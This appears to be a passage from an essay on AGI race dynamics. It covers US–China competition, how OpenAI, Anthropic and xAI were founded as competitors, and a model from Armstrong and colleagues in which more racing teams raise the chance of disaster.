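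*Against racing to AGI* argues that China would be substantially less likely to race if the United States did not. In 2025 it cited several signs that there was no race yet, such as low government investment, researchers who still moved between countries, and companies that published their best models. The movement of researchers was already becoming more restricted. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported early that year that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The paper also takes no position on what the United States should do if it were certain that China would race regardless, as many supporters of the China argument believe.

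The expectation of a race has more clearly fulfilled itself among American companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that December. Several of its researchers later left over doubts about its direction and started Anthropic in 2021. Musk started xAI in 2023. Each group expected a race and wanted a more trustworthy team in it, and each added another competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the enmity between teams (*e*) is 1 and every team knows the others' abilities, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.
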